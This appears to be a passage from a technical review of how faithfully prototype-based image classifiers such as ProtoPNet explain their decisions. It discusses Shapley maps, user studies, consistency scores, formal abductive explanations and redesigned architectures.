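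Others dispute that satisfying the axioms makes an attribution faithful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at some practical tasks, such as identifying features that a model should not be using. For a well-defined question, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better.

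*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) starts from minimal rules, which are the smallest sets of input values that guarantee a given output. It proves that for some yes-or-no functions, features that appear in none of these rules get larger Shapley values than features that appear in at least one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, object to linearity because it allows functions that differ in important ways to have identical Shapley values.

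ProtoPFaith's maps are more faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, than enlarged similarity maps because they depend on how the network processes the pixels. But each map shows only how much each pixel changes the distance on average, compared with a chosen baseline.

### Maps that cover most of the picture

Most ProtoPFaith maps of bird prototypes mark the body and head but also large parts of the background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes encode most of the image and that a small cropped patch can no longer represent one. In the small X-ray network, however, most of the image had little effect.

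This seems to conflict with Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion curves, in which removing less than 2% of the photograph cut some ProtoPNets' similarity scores by 80%. But deleting a few pixels can also break a match that needs many pixels together, and Shapley values would divide the credit among all the pixels the match needs.

The two studies also measure different quantities. With ε at 0.0001, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls by 80% from its maximum once the squared distance reaches 0.19. If the blank picture were at a squared distance of 10, 0.19 would be less than 2% of the total that the Shapley values divide among the pixels. Most of the drop in the deletion curve would then occur over a small part of the increase in distance. The formula is only part of the explanation, since the curves also differed between ProtoPNets built on different networks.

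The results are therefore compatible, but neither study applied the other's method to its own models. A direct comparison would compute a Shapley map, measure the share of total attribution in its top 2% of pixels, and then delete those pixels from the image and rerun the same model. Until someone does this, the wide maps are weak evidence about how much of the picture a prototype encodes. Some of the spread could come from DASP's approximations or from averaging over half-blank pictures. PRP maps can also be diffuse, and Meinert and colleagues could not determine why this happens for ProtoPNet.

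### Making the maps easier to read

Wolf and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithful explanations and ones that people can understand, which are usually sparse or local. A user can compare two small patches at a glance, but not two maps with 50,176 values each. But they see a benefit in fine detail for medicine. When signs of pneumonia lie behind the ribs, their maps can leave the ribs out, which a rectangular crop could not do.

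Using regions instead of pixels as the players can make Shapley maps more readable. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses shapes found in the image and replaces absent shapes with mid-grey. *ShapBPT* (2026) divides the image into a hierarchy of regions and considers only some of their combinations. With 15 regions, computing exact Shapley values for a prototype's distance would take 32,768 evaluations, about a fiftieth of the number ProtoPFaith uses. However, the values would depend on how the program drew the regions, and a single value for a whole wing could not separate the effect of its colour bar from that of its outline.

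Maps can be hard to read even when the contributions are exact rather than approximated. The network in *SIC* reduces its calculation for each image to a single weighted sum of the pixels, so it can compute contributions exactly. In its chest X-ray model, the maps for two of the stored training images in each class still covered most of the picture, and *SIC* describes them as hard to interpret.

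## Whether similarity inside the network is similarity a person can see

Even an exact map of pixel contributions shows only where a match is. A map that correctly marks a woodpecker's head could look the same whether the network responded to the red crown, the outline of the bill or a pixel pattern that nobody can see. A reader still has to compare the two patches and guess what matched.

Guessing what a prototype represents from its nearest training images is safe only if similarity in latent space matches similarity a person can see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues split this condition into two requirements. Patches that get a high similarity score should look alike to a person, and patches that look alike to a person should get similar scores. They tested each requirement in a separate experiment, and ProtoPNet failed both.

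### A head that matches a stomach

The noise experiment starts with a correctly classified CUB photograph and one of its highest-scoring prototypes, for example a head that matches the bird's head. It then uses 40 steps of projected gradient descent to search for noise that lowers the prototype's similarity at the head and raises it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range. Unlike the misalignment benchmark, which alters only pixels outside the box, this attack adds noise to the patches whose similarity it is trying to change.

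Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on 200 photographs per model, using the five highest-scoring prototypes for each photograph. They also tested adversarial training as a defence, which adds such noise to the training images so that the network learns to withstand it.

| Starting network | Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Photographs where the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
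| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The attack counts as successful on a photograph if any one of the five prototypes moves, so the success rates are higher than they would be for a single prototype. If the five attempts were independent, a success rate of 65% per prototype would produce an overall rate of 99.5%. The defence removes well over half of the successes but lowers accuracy by about 20 points.

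A better saliency map would not help here. After the attack, the best match is at the stomach, so a faithful map has to mark the stomach. The reader sees a head beside a stomach with a high score and cannot tell from either picture why the score is high. But this is again a worst case, and Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising".

### Compression artefacts as a hidden feature

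The JPEG experiment is closer to something that could happen by accident. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and leaves faint blocks and smears. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed every photograph of those species to 20% quality, and trained ProtoPNets on these and the unaltered photographs of the other species. A hospital might create a similar mixture without noticing if most of its images of one disease came from a different scanner.

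They then tested each model on photographs compressed in the same way and on the clean originals:

| Starting network | Same 100 species compressed | All photographs clean |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The two tests use identical photographs for the other 100 species, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from the species whose training photographs were compressed. These species make up about half the test set, so their accuracy fell by 63 to 72 points. The models therefore relied heavily on compression artefacts to recognise them.

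The display did not reveal this. On compressed photographs, it showed heads matching heads, with high scores. On the clean versions, which look nearly the same to a person, those prototypes' scores dropped sharply, and different prototypes often scored highest. PRP maps could reveal the yellow square on the stop signs because the square occupied a separate part of the image. Compression artefacts cover the whole picture, including the bird, so a map can correctly mark the head and still mislead the reader about what the prototype matched.

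This remedy reduces accuracy less than the one for the noise attack. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species, the models reached 76.3% to 77.7% on clean photographs, close to ordinary ProtoPNets. The scores became much steadier but still varied somewhat. Hoffmann and colleagues could choose this remedy only because they knew which artefact they had planted.

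### Adding a "because" to the display

One way to find out what matched is to change a single visible property of the photograph and see whether the score falls. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues did this in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), using five alterations:

- **Hue:** shift every colour along the colour wheel, so that a blue bird becomes purple.
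- **Saturation:** average the photograph with its greyscale version.
- **Contrast:** average it with a uniform grey of the same mean brightness.
- **Shape:** bend it along sine waves in both directions.
- **Texture:** smooth away fine detail with a noise-removal filter that keeps the outlines.

For one photograph, the importance of a property is the drop in similarity score from *g* to *ĝ*. The program measures both scores at the same cell, so the best match cannot move elsewhere. For a prototype in general, it averages the drops over all training photographs *k* and gives more weight to those that match the prototype well:

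$$\phi=\frac{\sum_k (g_k-\hat g_k)\,g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

Suppose a prototype scores 6, 3 and 0.1 on three photographs, and a change of hue lowers the scores by 1.5, 0.9 and 0. The plain average of the drops is 0.8, but the third photograph doesn't contain the prototype, so its drop of 0 isn't evidence of how much the prototype depends on hue. Weighting each drop by the photograph's original score gives an average of 1.29.

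In a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy, one prototype showed a pair of webbed feet. Hue was by far its most important property, and shape counted for little, although a person would assume that shape mattered. The best-matching test photographs from other species confirmed this, because they showed red feet that were not webbed. Another prototype showed a red eye but matched black-eyed birds. Hue had little importance for it, and the photographs it matched had dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much the same to a person, but one responded mainly to shape and contrast, two to hue and one to texture.

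These examples are persuasive because the matched photographs support them, but the statistical check is less persuasive. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues report that importance scores from training and test photographs do not differ, and cite t-tests with extremely small p-values. A small p-value in a t-test is evidence of a difference, so either they misreported the test or the result contradicts their claim.

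The ranking of properties also depends on how strongly each one is altered. The researchers tuned all five alterations to shift the network's latent output by the same average distance, a reasonable choice but not the only one. A stronger change of hue would make hue look more important for every prototype. Comparing one property between prototypes, as with the feet and the eye, is safer.

The method doesn't show which part of the photograph affected the score, because each alteration changes the whole image. If the score falls when the hue changes, the cause could be the red of the feet or the blue of the water around them, since the cell's receptive field includes both. The display therefore shows where the match lies and lists the properties that mattered, but those properties may not come from the matched region. Altering the hue of the feet alone would show whether their hue mattered.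 The list also includes only properties someone thought to test, so compression artefacts would have appeared, if at all, as "texture".

Later methods use larger vocabularies. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) criticises existing explanations of image similarity because most are saliency maps, which often leave the reason unclear. It instead uses concept activation vectors, directions in latent space that correspond to concepts such as stripes, and ranks them by their effect on the similarity score. Because a program extracts these directions automatically, a person may not recognise every one. A vision-language model can also describe the two patches in words, but Elhadri and colleagues warn that its description shows only what that model detects in the patches, which may not be what the classifier used.

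### Asking people whether the patches look alike

Kim, Meister and colleagues ran the first large user study of prototype classifiers, *HIVE* (2021). They recruited 950 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 experiments, and most knew little about machine learning. The bird experiments compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that display heat maps, Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM uses gradients to draw a coarse heat map for an ordinary classifier, and BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

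In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing right. The researchers hid the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The last column covers photographs that the classifier got right:

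| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

In the agreement task, participants told right from wrong predictions better with ProtoPNet's explanations than with the others, by about 20 points, but they still believed more than half of its wrong predictions. In the distinction task, Grad-CAM's heat maps did better than either kind of prototype. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing patches with saliency maps, but the comparison is indirect because each method explained a different classifier. The ProtoTree task also differed because participants had to work through the last two branching points themselves.

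Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its match. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value means agreement. Neither was statistically significant, and they concluded that there is a gap between the model's scores and human ratings here too. However, the p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what these correlations would give with only ten data points. With so few, even a fairly strong correlation can miss significance, so the evidence of a gap is much weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree.

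Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) raised other objections to HIVE in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. People interpret rating scales differently, the experiments covered only two prototype models and one set of bird photographs, and the rectangular crops could include parts of the bird that the heat map didn't mark. They replaced the rectangle with a contour around the area where the heat map exceeds 70%, and asked people to choose between pairs of pictures instead of rating them.

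They tested seven methods on birds, cars and a set of ImageNet cats and dogs, again with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test. The methods included Deformable ProtoPNet, which builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another; SPARROW, which trains ProtoPNet's prototypes to be more coherent; and ACE, which groups similar image fragments into concepts and does not classify images. Participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of the subject and nothing else (1,304 pairs), and whether a prototype and its match showed the same thing (1,984 pairs). In a third task, they guessed which class the model had chosen (607 explanations).

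| Method | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Model's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Participants accepted fewer than half of each method's matches, even though the researchers had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. Evidently, you can't tell what a prototype will match from how sensible it looks. Participants accepted nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches.

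The high figures in the last column do not contradict this. For each photograph, participants saw the ten strongest prototypes, each with a class number and a relative confidence, so they could find the answer by adding up the confidences for each class without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool did badly because each of its prototypes belongs to several classes.

The middle column may exaggerate the gap, because the contours still come from the enlarged similarity map. If that map marks the wrong place, people will see two unlike regions even when the network matched two similar ones. This matters most for ProtoTree, whose display did little better than random pixels in the deletion test on birds. The study also lacks an upper reference point, such as how often the same people would accept two heads of one species that an expert had paired. Both studies therefore show that the display as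 a whole often fails to convince people, but not how much of this comes from marking the wrong place and how much from a lack of visible likeness. Researchers could separate the two by showing the same match once as a crop and once as a full PRP map, but no user study appears to have done this.

Smaller studies have found similar results. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people judged prototypes from 30 ImageNet classes and found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class.

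*ProDG* (2026) generates its prototypes instead of using real training patches. Participants rated how similar the prototypes were to the input image, from 1 to 5, and used them to choose between classes. They chose less accurately on birds than on ImageNet, which the paper attributes to how similar the species look. Such ratings can rise just because a generator produces more convincing images, regardless of what the classifier uses. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) describes human judgments as infeasible at scale and replaces them with LPIPS and DISTS, two formulas designed to track human perception. By these measures, its prototypes are on average 17% closer to the input images than those of the best earlier model, across five datasets. But both formulas compare feature vectors from a neural network, so this tests one latent space against another.

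### Consistency and stability scores

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, wanted a measure that needs no human judges. They use the 15 body parts labelled in each CUB photograph:

1. Enlarge the prototype's similarity map and place a box of 72 × 72 pixels around its highest point.
2. Record which labelled body parts lie inside the box.
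3. Repeat this for all test photographs of the prototype's species. For each part, compute the share of photographs showing it in which the box contains it.
4. Call the prototype consistent if this share reaches 80% for at least one part.

The consistency score is the percentage of consistent prototypes. If a prototype's box contains the crown in 25 of the 28 photographs where the crown is visible, the share is 89% and the prototype passes. For the stability score, they add random noise to each photograph and count how often the box still contains exactly the same parts. These are the results with ResNet-34:

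| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Huang and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on five networks, and its consistency stayed between 15.1% and 31.6% on all of them, so most of its prototypes matched different body parts in different images, even within one species. The stability scores depend more on the details of the test. In their supplement, they replaced the random noise with noise chosen to mislead the model, and ProtoPNet's stability fell from 53.8% to 26.2%.

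Both scores use the enlarged map to place the box, so they share its weakness. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* therefore computes consistency from PRP maps, as one of 22 measures. *Tell me why* (2025) adapted both scores to the computer-drawn FunnyBirds, where the exact extent of all five parts is known. That makes the labels more precise, but Davoodi and colleagues argue that automatic measures, though useful, can't replace human judges. HIVE offers some support for this view, as it found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well Grad-CAM's heat map was centred on the object.

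The box is also large, covering about 10% of the photograph, and seven of the 15 labelled parts are on or next to the head. A prototype could move from the throat to the forehead and still pass, as long as an eye stays in the box.

Consistency measures where a prototype matches but not what it matches. A prototype that responded to compression artefacts on the head would get a perfect score, while one that responded to bright yellow anywhere on the bird might fail, although a person would understand it at once. Consistency scores and human judgements do disagree in practice. TesNet leads the earlier models on both consistency and Davoodi and colleagues' similarity task, but ProtoPNet, which has one of the lowest consistency scores, came second with human judges. This comparison is rough because the studies used different starting networks.

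### How far better training narrows the gap

Huang and colleagues found that more accurate models generally had higher consistency and stability, and that ProtoPNet's consistency rose during training. They infer that accuracy and interpretability support each other, because a model that compares a head with a stomach will make mistakes. Their model adds a training term that keeps the deep layers' spatial pattern close to that of an early layer, where each cell still depends on a small area. It also stops prototypes of one species from affecting the totals of others. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency 4 to 9 points higher than earlier models on four networks.

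Training can also make scores less sensitive to changes that people ignore, as in PIP-Net. Moffett and colleagues' cosine models did better with human judges. Both are improvements, but each covers only the alterations or the comparison that its designers considered.

A newer starting network does not by itself make prototypes more consistent. When Huang and colleagues put ProtoPNet on three vision transformers, its consistency was 27.3%, 12.3% and 16.9%, no better than on convolutional networks. With their training method, the same transformers reached 49% to 58%.

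Davoodi and colleagues noticed that training a network to classify well need not make its prototypes look like the images they match, because a photograph only has to lie closer to a prototype of its own class than to those of other classes. It may be far from all of them. With a single prototype for each of seven kinds of cat and dog, TesNet was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes looked very little like what they matched. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of transformer-based bird classifiers with patches from photographs of cars. After fine-tuning, two of the three classifiers were within three percentage points of their original accuracy.

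## From a few displayed prototypes to the whole decision

Even a display that correctly showed where and why one prototype matched would explain only one of the scores used to choose the class. A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes and 400,000 weights connecting them to the species, one for each pair, so each prototype can raise or lower any species' total score.

Most of these weights end up at zero. In the ProtoPNets that *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* trained on CUB, 99.3% of them did, leaving about 14 non-zero weights per species. But many prototypes respond to each photograph. On average, 1,348 of the 2,000 scored more than a tenth as high as the best-matching prototype.

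Designers usually decide how many prototypes to show before the program sees the photograph. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) shows the three that score highest, and Schlinge and colleagues examine the top five because users normally see only a few. Others also use the weights. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) ranks prototypes by how much they contributed to the class, and PIP-Net, as *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes it, shows every prototype whose weight for the class exceeds a threshold. These rules can produce different lists. For example, a prototype with a score of 2 and a weight of 15 contributes 30 points, twice as much as one with a score of 3 and a weight of 5.

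### Same three matches, different species

A hypothetical model distinguishes two species, using five prototypes for each. Every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

| Prototypes | Scores, first photograph | Scores, second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Red-bellied, belly | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Red-bellied, two others | 1.0 each | 1.0 each |
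| Red-cockaded, all five | 1.5 each | 4.0 each |
| **Red-bellied total** | **17.5** | **17.5** |
| **Red-cockaded total** | **7.5** | **20.0** |

A display of the top three matches would be the same for both photographs, and all three matches support the red-bellied woodpecker. But the model classifies the second bird as red-cockaded because of five moderate matches that the display leaves out.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which a royal penguin's beak is the best match in two pictures, but the network classifies one as a royal penguin and the other as an emperor.

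The real woodpecker display from Chen and colleagues has the same gap. Its three red-bellied rows add 16.9 points. The three red-cockaded rows add 7.0, with the lowest adding 2.1. If each of the seven red-cockaded prototypes not shown also added 2.1, that species would reach 21.5 points, so the visible rows alone don't rule out a higher score for red-cockaded.

### A list long enough to guarantee the class

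An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that guarantee the output, so every input for which those facts hold gets the same answer. In image classification, the facts were originally the values of particular pixels. Finding a small enough set of pixels requires an automated prover, which becomes very slow for large networks, and the result is hard to interpret.

Soria and colleagues instead build explanations from facts about the comparisons in latent space, such as "the patch at cell 12 has a similarity of 3.3 to prototype 40", and call the result an abductive latent explanation. With 49 cells and 2,000 prototypes, there are 98,000 such facts. Together they always guarantee the predicted class, since the model uses nothing else. The goal is to find a subset from which no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee.

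Their simplest method uses whole similarity scores and keeps ProtoPNet's habit of showing the best matches first:

1. List the highest-scoring prototype that is not yet on the list.
2. Assume only that every unlisted prototype scores somewhere between 0 and the lowest listed score.
3. For each rival class, work out the worst case. An unlisted prototype gets the highest score allowed if its weight is larger for the rival than for the predicted class, and 0 otherwise.
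4. Stop if the predicted class still beats every rival. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Write $w_{jc}$ for the weight between prototype *j* and the predicted class *c*, $w_{jk}$ for its weight with a rival *k*, and $a_j^*$ for its worst-case score. The condition for stopping is that, for every rival,

$$\sum_j (w_{jc}-w_{jk})\,a_j^*\ \ge\ 0$$

For the first photograph in the table, the top three matches guarantee the red-bellied woodpecker 15.5 points, but the five red-cockaded prototypes could still score up to 4.5 each, or 22.5 in total. The fourth match, a red-cockaded prototype with a score of 1.5, is enough to determine the class. No unlisted prototype can score more than 1.5, so the red-cockaded total is at most 7.5. The second photograph needs nine of the ten prototypes to determine its class.

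### Using the distances between prototypes

This method allows all the unlisted prototypes to score highly at once, which may be impossible. Prototypes have fixed positions in latent space, so a latent patch close to one prototype can't also be close to another that is far from the first.

Soria and colleagues use this in two ways, the first of which relies on the triangle inequality. If a patch is at distance 0.2 from one prototype, and a second prototype is at distance 1.0 from the first, then the patch must be between 0.8 and 1.2 from the second. ProtoPNet's formula converts those distances to similarities between 0.53 and 0.94, so the list can leave out the second comparison. But a prototype's score is its highest similarity at any cell, so the program has to bound the similarity at all 49 cells before it can bound the score.

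The second way combines distances. A patch at distance *r*₁ from one prototype and *r*₂ from another lies where two spheres meet. If the prototypes are a distance *d* apart, the smallest ball that contains this intersection has radius

$$\sqrt{r_1^2-a^2},\qquad a=\frac{d^2+r_1^2-r_2^2}{2d}$$

Here *a* is how far the ball's centre lies from the first prototype, measured towards the second. If the distances are 0.8 and 0.6 and the prototypes are 1.0 apart, *a* is 0.64 and the radius is 0.48. Each additional distance can shrink the ball and tighten the limits on the remaining prototypes.

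The formula that Soria and colleagues print for the ball's centre is wrong when *r*₂² is larger than *r*₁² + *d*². In that case *a* is negative and the centre belongs on the side of the first prototype that faces away from the second. The formula always places it on the side that faces the second, so the ball can miss the patch altogether. If the code follows the printed formula, some of this method's guarantees may not hold. The other two methods don't use the formula.

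With either way of using distances, the program adds comparisons until the class is certain, then removes any that turn out to be unnecessary. It needs no external prover.

### How long the lists are

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives average list lengths for five of these collections. Oxford Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog, Oxford Flowers has 102 kinds of flower, and CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten broad classes.

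| Images | Prototypes listed, correct predictions | Prototypes listed, wrong predictions | Comparisons by triangle inequality, correct | Comparisons by triangle inequality, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Oxford Pets | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Oxford Flowers | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |

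A correct answer on CUB therefore needs about 20 times as many prototypes as a display of ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ProtoPNet explanations from these models are misleading, but a list that leaves out prototypes can still be accurate about the ones it includes. Their conclusion is also too strong for the cars, where correct predictions need an average of 12 prototypes, which suggests that ten are often enough.

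The lists are long partly because of the networks and partly because of the method, although the paper presents their length only as a finding about the networks. The first method has to add prototypes in order of score, even when a lower-scoring one would help more, and it guards against combinations of scores that no photograph could produce. 217 is therefore an upper limit on how many prototypes a guarantee needs.

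The figures of 98,000 for CUB and 18,130 for Oxford Pets are the total numbers of comparisons in those models, so every wrong prediction tested apparently needed all of them. This is hard to believe if the lists contain nothing unnecessary, because leaving out a single comparison between one cell and a distant prototype should rarely put the class in doubt. Soria and colleagues report that they sometimes had to widen their limits because of errors in the software that computes distances. The wider limits may have prevented the program from removing any comparisons.

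The simpler lists are also longer for wrong predictions than for correct ones, and Soria and colleagues suggest using list length as a sign of uncertainty. Wrong predictions probably need longer lists because the leading classes have close totals. If so, the margin between the two highest totals would indicate uncertainty about as well and take almost no computation, but Soria and colleagues do not compare the two measures.

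### Extending the method to other models

The limits on distance apply only to models that measure ordinary distance. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, derive limits for four other designs:

- **Cosine similarity (TesNet):** Cosines do not obey the triangle inequality, but angles do. A patch 20° from one prototype, which is itself 60° from another, must be between 40° and 80° from the other, so their cosine similarity is between 0.17 and 0.77. The method assumes that all latent patches have length 1.
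- **PIP-Net:** The values at each cell sum to 1. If the listed prototypes account for 0.9 at some cell, no other prototype can exceed 0.1 there.
- **Gaussian prototypes:** Each prototype has its own spread. The program converts scores back to distances, applies the method with spheres and converts the results to scores again.
- **ProtoPool:** The score is the highest similarity minus the average, so the program limits the two parts separately.

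Listing the best-scoring prototypes in order works for every model. The results on CUB, with standard deviations, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes listed | Prototypes in the model | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 | 2,000 | 0.3 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 | about 220 | 0.2 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
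| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 | about 770 | 1.0 |

TesNet was the most accurate of these models and needed less than a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, so short lists need not reduce accuracy. The standard deviation of its prototype count is far larger than the average, so many photographs need only a few prototypes while some need hundreds. Soria and colleagues do not report correct and wrong predictions separately for these models. The ProtoPNet figure is well above the 239 that the 2025 study found over all its CUB predictions, at about the same accuracy, so list length evidently varies between trained versions of the same design.

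Methods that use the geometry of the latent space take much longer. For ProtoPNet on CUB, the method based on the triangle inequality took an average of three and a half minutes per photograph, and the one based on spheres took 41 minutes. Their lists contained 1,950 and 1,349 comparisons, respectively. For TesNet and the Gaussian model, both methods ran out of time.

### Negative weights, sparse layers and paths

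Negative weights make a decision harder to display. When a photograph resembles a prototype of one species, a negative weight lowers the score of another, and a list of the matches that support the predicted species omits these subtractions. Chen and colleagues' last round of training pushes such weights towards 0, but some remain negative. The ProtoPNets in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* had about one negative weight for every four positive ones on CUB, even though Schlinge and colleagues had started the weights between prototypes and other species at 0 instead of −0.5.

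An example in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) supports keeping negative evidence. Two classes share every feature except one, which only the first class has. If only the presence of a feature counts, the second class can never receive as much evidence as the first. Counting the feature's absence as evidence for the second class makes up the difference. A negative weight in ProtoPNet is only a partial solution, because it lowers the second class's total when the feature is present but adds nothing when it is absent.

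NP-ProtoPNet (2021), a version of ProtoPNet for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays, deliberately uses negative evidence. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) warns that such evidence can dominate. The model may have high confidence that an image is not in classes A, B or C, but only mild confidence that it resembles D. A display for D would then show a weak match even though the model predicts D confidently.

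PIP-Net allows no negative weights, and more than 99% of its weights are zero. Nauta and colleagues designed it this way partly because an explanation with 2,000 prototypes can overwhelm a user, and they show an example with three prototypes for the correct class. Listing every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class gives that class's exact total, so the program only has to find upper bounds for the other classes' totals. On Oxford Pets, this method needed 30 prototypes, compared with 131 when listing them by score. On CUB, it needed about 216, compared with 18 when listing by score. Listing by class assumes that an unlisted prototype could reach the maximum score of 1, whereas listing by score limits it to the lowest score on the list.

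ProtoTree most reliably shortens the list of prototypes to check. The path for a CUB photograph has 8.3 prototypes on average. In one version of the tree, the program turns right if the similarity exceeds 0.5 and left otherwise, so the turns along the path determine the answer. Nauta and colleagues found that this version agrees with the full weighted average for 98.7% of photographs and is only 0.13 percentage points less accurate. Combining five trees raises accuracy from 82.2% to 87.2%, with at most 45 prototypes to check.

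However, a left turn means that none of the photograph's 49 cells resembles the prototype closely enough, so the display has no matching patch to put a box round. The deletion tests showed that even the boxes for right turns may be in the wrong place.

### What a guarantee in latent space covers

An abductive latent explanation starts from the latent patches and does not show which pixels produced them. In the noise attack by Hoffmann and colleagues, a bird's stomach matched a head prototype. A formal explanation of that prediction could include this match and still be correct, because any image with the same latent comparisons gets the same class. The guarantee doesn't extend to a photograph that looks the same to a person but has different latent comparisons.

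The guarantee also applies only to images with exactly the listed scores, and hardly any other photograph will have the same 217 scores. In practice, it establishes that the scores left off the list could not have changed this prediction, but not that every bird with such a head and wing is a red-bellied woodpecker.

A shorter list can still be useful, because someone checking a classifier may only need to find one bad reason. Soria and colleagues accept that explanations with thousands of comparisons are too large for people to use. One branch point in a ProtoTree, for example, separates gray catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually appear against sky or water. The leaf match alone doesn't determine the species, but if the display locates it correctly, it shows that the tree uses the background.

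A short display can also show how much it omits. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, one extra row for everything not shown would add 15.8 points for the red-bellied woodpecker and 9.9 for the red-cockaded. The reader could then check both totals, but still wouldn't know where the omitted points came from.

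## Models built so that the displayed region is the region used

Better maps and longer lists of prototypes describe a classifier more accurately but don't change it. Other researchers have redesigned the classifier so that pixels outside the displayed region can have little or no effect on the similarity score. They have shrunk each cell's receptive field, trained the network to ignore a region's surroundings, cut the picture into pieces before the network processes it, and stopped the parts of an object from exchanging information inside a vision transformer.

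### Smaller windows

Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet (2023) by cutting off a standard convolutional network at an earlier layer. This leaves fewer filters and pooling steps between the pixels and each cell, so each cell depends on a smaller window of the photograph. They chose where to cut by testing many networks on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, to find those with both small windows and high accuracy.

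To draw a window correctly, the program has to know exactly which pixels can affect each cell. PixPNet's algorithm, FunctionalRF, works this out for any arrangement of layers, including branching ones:

1. Give each pixel a receptive field that consists of the pixel itself.
2. Go through the network's operations in order, so that each operation comes after the ones that supply its inputs.
3. For every value an operation produces, combine the receptive fields of the values it uses.
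4. Merge blocks of pixels where possible, to save memory and time.

The display then shows the window of the best-matching cell. For a heat map, the program sets every pixel to zero, then raises each one to the highest similarity among the cells whose windows contain it. If the windows of two cells with similarities 6 and 4 overlap, for example, the overlap gets 6.

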